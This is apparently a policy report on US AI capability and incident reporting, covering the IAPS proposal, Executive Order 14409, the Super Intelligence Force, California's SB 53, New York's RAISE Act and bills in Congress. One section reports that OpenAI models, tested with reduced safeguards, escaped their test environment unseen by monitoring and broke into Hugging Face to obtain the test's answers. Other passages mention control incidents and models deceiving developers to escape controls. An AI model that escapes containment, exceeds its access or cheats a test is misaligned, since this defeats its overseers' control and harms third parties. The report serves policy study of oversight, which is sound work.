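Biological threats would require far more warning time. A model that can design a pathogen does not produce a vaccine as quickly, and governments need years to stockpile protective equipment and set up outbreak detection. Leicht and Phillips-Robins concluded that much of this work has to start before a dangerous model exists. In that case, a report about a particular model would come too late to begin the defence, though officials could still use it to decide which preparations to speed up.

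### Sudden jumps and the computing threshold

IAPS designed the office as a "fire alarm" for sudden jumps, and continuous monitoring would follow if the danger grew. Agencies would then track gradual improvements, including those that developers make after training, and exchange information with developers more often so that both could react faster. The Federation of American Scientists memo made this change depend on "more concrete evidence" of a threat to national security but did not specify how much would be enough.

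Mythos looked like a jump in some ways but not in others. It was the first model to complete the British institute's simulated attacks, the kind of result that would set off a fire alarm. Mozilla's tenfold increase also suggests a jump, but it comes from comparing two browser releases, not from a controlled experiment. The ability to find flaws improved more gradually. Anthropic itself said that many models already on general sale could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. An office waiting for an alarm might have overlooked this steady improvement, which was already useful to attackers.

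The reporting duty also relies on training compute to identify the models worth watching. Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability, because a developer that trains a model on a stronger model's outputs can reach a similar ability with less compute of its own. Tools added after training weaken the link further, because they can make a model better at finding flaws without more training. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers software that helps its public models map a program's code, divide the search for flaws among several agents and sort the results.

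The memo addresses part of this problem by letting officials lower the computing threshold. That would cover more models, but the required reports would still describe only tests done during training and before release. The law would also need to require later testing to detect whether new tools had made a model dangerous a year after its release.

### Capabilities or incidents

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a detailed case for incident reporting in *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (April 2025). It modelled its plan on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. Before deploying a system, a developer would write a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours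 of discovering an incident, and the government could investigate and order changes to the company's safety procedures.

The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that capability reports, unlike incident reports, come before the harm. This argument is most persuasive for harms that cannot be undone, such as an engineered epidemic, because people should learn that a model can help start one before it happens.

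The Hugging Face incident shows a weakness in that reply. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible. The harm happened during the kind of test meant to produce a capability report, so a report on the results would have come too late to prevent it.

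An earlier report on the same models might have helped, since it would have listed OpenAI's safeguards and let officials ask how well the company contained its tests. But a list of planned safeguards could not have shown that they would fail. Only the incident revealed that the models would leave the test environment and that the monitoring would miss it. IAPS had partly allowed for this by suggesting that developers might also share information about a model's tendency to cause extreme harm, as well as its abilities.

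Apollo's definition also has a gap, because it relies on an argument written for a system that the developer is about to deploy, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Federal guidance from October 2026 covers such cases more directly. As Hoefer explains, an AI agent's significant uninstructed actions count as a "control incident" if they compromise its operator's safeguards, even if they affect nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses, which can reveal a recurring fault before it causes harm.

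The two kinds of report reveal different problems. Mythos gave officials reason to act before anyone had used it in a known attack, when an incident system would have had nothing to report. The false tip in Philadelphia required no dangerous capability, because the model only filled in a form on a public website.

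## How much of the proposal has been adopted?

No known bill, executive order or other official document credits the memo or the longer report, though an obscure hearing record might. The federal measure closest to the proposal is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien wrote that the order advanced several recommendations from a memo IAPS had published a month earlier. They did not mention the 2024 proposal, although O'Brien had helped write both versions of it. The similarities described here therefore do not prove that the proposal influenced policy. Officials could have reached the same ideas independently, since the proposal borrowed heavily from cybersecurity practices they already knew.

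The federal government has adopted much of the testing that IAPS wanted and is building a system for reporting incidents. But it no longer has the mandatory reports that the proposal depended on.

### The end of mandatory federal reporting

In September 2024, less than three months after the memo, BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 routine. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or planned to do so within six months. The rule dealt with collecting reports but would not have created an office to sort them by urgency and send them to agencies such as CISA.

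BIS took public comments until 11 October and had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. On his first day, 20 January 2025, he revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another order that week required officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. The Federation of American Scientists memo had warned less than seven months earlier that the reporting duty might not survive a change of administration.

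Government testing of AI models continued on a voluntary basis. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the lead in testing the most advanced models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not cover every leading developer and did not require anyone to publish the results.

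### What Executive Order 14409 created

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The memo had also called its proposed office a clearinghouse, but the two would do different jobs. The Treasury's version coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real, and helps to prioritise and distribute patches. A company would tell it about a bug that a model had found, but the order does not call for the company to report that the model is good at finding bugs.

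In the hypothetical hacking case, such a clearinghouse would help with the patching near the end but would not do the coordinator's work. The Congressional Research Service described the clearinghouse's purpose more broadly, as centralising information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, so in practice it may cover more than software flaws. Its funding was unclear, because the order relied on existing appropriations and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

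Information about capabilities goes to the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still in development, which is the order's nearest equivalent to a capability report. The order selects models by what they can do rather than by how much computing went into training them, which avoids one weakness of the IAPS plan. But an independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability can't easily tell whether it meets a classified threshold.

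Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government would therefore get access before companies like those in Project Glasswing, and the public might wait much longer. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

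The order is closest to the IAPS proposal in its help for defenders. It directed CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to obtain for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Kraprayoon, a co-author of the 2024 memo, warned in the IAPS response that access to a powerful model would not be enough for a hospital with a small security team, which would need both tools that fit its work and people to install them.

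The order's tests measure only hacking, one of the six threat areas in the 2024 proposal. Another IAPS researcher, Theo Bearman, feared that the government would not see dangers in other areas, such as biological weapons, before they materialised. He also doubted that 30 days was long enough, because outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allowed them. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the order gives no role to the National Security Council, to which IAPS would have sent the most severe cases.

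### Too much government, or too little

Some critics thought that even a voluntary process gave officials too much influence. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the rejection of licensing. But he objected to the government helping to choose the trusted partners, which could favour some firms over their competitors. He feared that voluntary cooperation would become "an unofficial system of AI governance". His colleague Jessica Melugin also saw room for later overreach and wanted Congress to deliberate carefully.

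This objection also applies to the IAPS proposal, because its working groups would have given selected companies early knowledge of a serious threat and perhaps early use of a valuable model. The coordinator would have needed a fair way to choose those companies.

Other critics thought the administration had wasted time. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled", as quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. He said parts of the order rehashed proposals from Biden's 2023 order. The Congressional Research Service listed practical weaknesses in a voluntary system: a major developer might decline to join, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress consider whether to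 require testing before release.

The government soon went beyond voluntary cooperation. Ten days after the order, it forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that officials used export controls on Fable and later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the Fable ban "chaotic" and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Crews had reason to worry about informal pressure, but the episode also strengthens the case for binding rules, because a law could specify in advance which findings would lead to restrictions and how companies could challenge them.

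### From capability tests to incident reports

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to discuss it, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests*. The process is classified, and few details were known about how it worked, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a developer must show or whether a poor result would delay a release.

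By October, the administration had turned its attention to incidents, and Trump had created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the White House explained in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority.

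After Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions on 9 October, the Force said that developers must report incidents immediately. Its leaders then warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

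Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build the reporting system. Stan reported that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) and other problems. The system is the closest the federal government has come to the single intake point that IAPS proposed, but it is for reporting incidents, and a company whose new model did well on a test of biological weapons design would have no incident to report.

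The Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, listed the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The study could lead to a broader system than the June order did, although the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

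The day after that meeting, three agencies published guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, one of which is to notify the government. Another, providing channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, resembles IAPS's 2024 recommendation that developers give independent researchers a way to report dangerous capabilities to them. According to Hoefer, the guidance also created channels for companies to share incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. Unless Michael's system takes over these channels, companies will again have to work out whom to tell, a problem the coordinator was supposed to solve.

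The task force softened its approach to companies in November. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) says that the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also wanted clearer, less duplicative reporting requirements. IAPS had asked for similar protection to be written into law. The task force's advice doesn't bind courts, and Hoefer pointed out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when.

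Meanwhile, CAISSI, the government's main testing body, was weakening. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political pressure could change or suppress its findings, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring it prominence and money. CAISSI had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

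If CAISI tests fewer models, or if other agencies doubt that its findings are independent, those agencies will have to rely more on what developers tell them.

### Reporting under state law

Mandatory reporting has made more progress in the states. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the IAPS memo uses. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

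Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union.

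SB 53 also requires something closer to a capability report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries could warn officials about a model before its release, though the company does the assessment and decides what the summary includes. The law protects employees who assess safety risks if they report serious dangers, and exempts the reports from public-records requests. The office may pass incident reports to other state agencies or the federal government, but doesn't have to.

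New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement California's SB 53. The study argues that how incident information is sorted is one of the choices that will affect how well SB 53 works, and that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

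Laws aimed at the largest developers miss some threats. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responded to New York's rules by calling for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. It cited a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, which changed its strategy as it spread between devices. People can misuse such models without any company running them, so there may be nobody with both the evidence and a duty to report.

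State offices are also poorly placed to do the coordinator's job. An emergency office in California can't direct CISA or the nuclear weapons agency, and a developer may have to send different reports to several states. Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 to counter varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described as costly.

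### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed the law IAPS wanted. Three major proposals were before Congress on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
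- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three go further than the 2024 proposal, which would have required companies to share information without restricting how they developed or released models. Evaluators inside a company could also see test results before anyone wrote a report, so the government would depend less on the company's willingness to disclose them. A new Commerce regulator would be in the same department as BIS, but it could stop a release, which might make companies less willing to volunteer bad news.

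### How IAPS changed its advice

By May 2026, IAPS was recommending a different arrangement. In their playbook *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino proposed that the White House make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the hub for information about AI risks, working with CAISI. They reasoned that ODNI was the natural place to collect classified intelligence, while CAISI was better placed to learn from companies and outside evaluators. ODNI would combine the information from both and send warnings to CISA and other defenders. The playbook does not mention BIS.

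The playbook also extended early warning beyond information from American companies. Rosen and Covino wanted ODNI to monitor foreign developers' computing power, research and models too. They estimated that China was seven to eight months behind the leading American companies. Officials would agree in advance which signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching and how to respond, for example with stronger export controls or more money for automated defence.

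Another change concerned models that companies use only internally. The memo's reporting duty suited models headed for release, but Rosen and Covino pointed out that companies often use their most capable models internally first and may never release them. They wanted CAISI to negotiate agreements to test these models, because existing agreements appeared to cover only those intended for release. In response to the June order, O'Brien also asked the NSA to include internal models when deciding which models to cover.

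The playbook relies on negotiated agreements and voluntary commitments, and does not repeat the call for mandatory capability reports. This may be because it was written for a White House considering executive action, while the 2024 memo was addressed to Congress. The playbook does recommend that the White House work with Congress to give CAISI a legal basis and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its budget.

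Some later events resemble this newer advice. For example, the Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, although the reporting system was assigned to a Pentagon official. The table compares five elements of the 2024 proposal with what governments have put in place or started to build. It leaves out the three bills because none is law.

| Measure | Mandatory capability reports | Central intake | Lead agencies for each threat | Legal protection for reporters | Government testing |
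|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Yes, above a computing threshold | Partly: BIS received reports but did not coordinate | Partly: some agencies had tasks | Little | Yes, through voluntary agreements |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No | No | Partly: CAISI leads testing | No | Yes, voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | Partly: for software flaws | Partly: for hacking only | Partly: confidentiality for models shared with the government | Yes, voluntary and for hacking only |
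| Super Intelligence Force and agency guidance (October–November 2026) | No: incidents only, with no law behind the demand | In development, for incidents | No | Advised, but not in law | No new testing |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Partly: incidents, and in California summaries of some risk assessments | Yes, within each state | No | Yes in California, for some employees | No |
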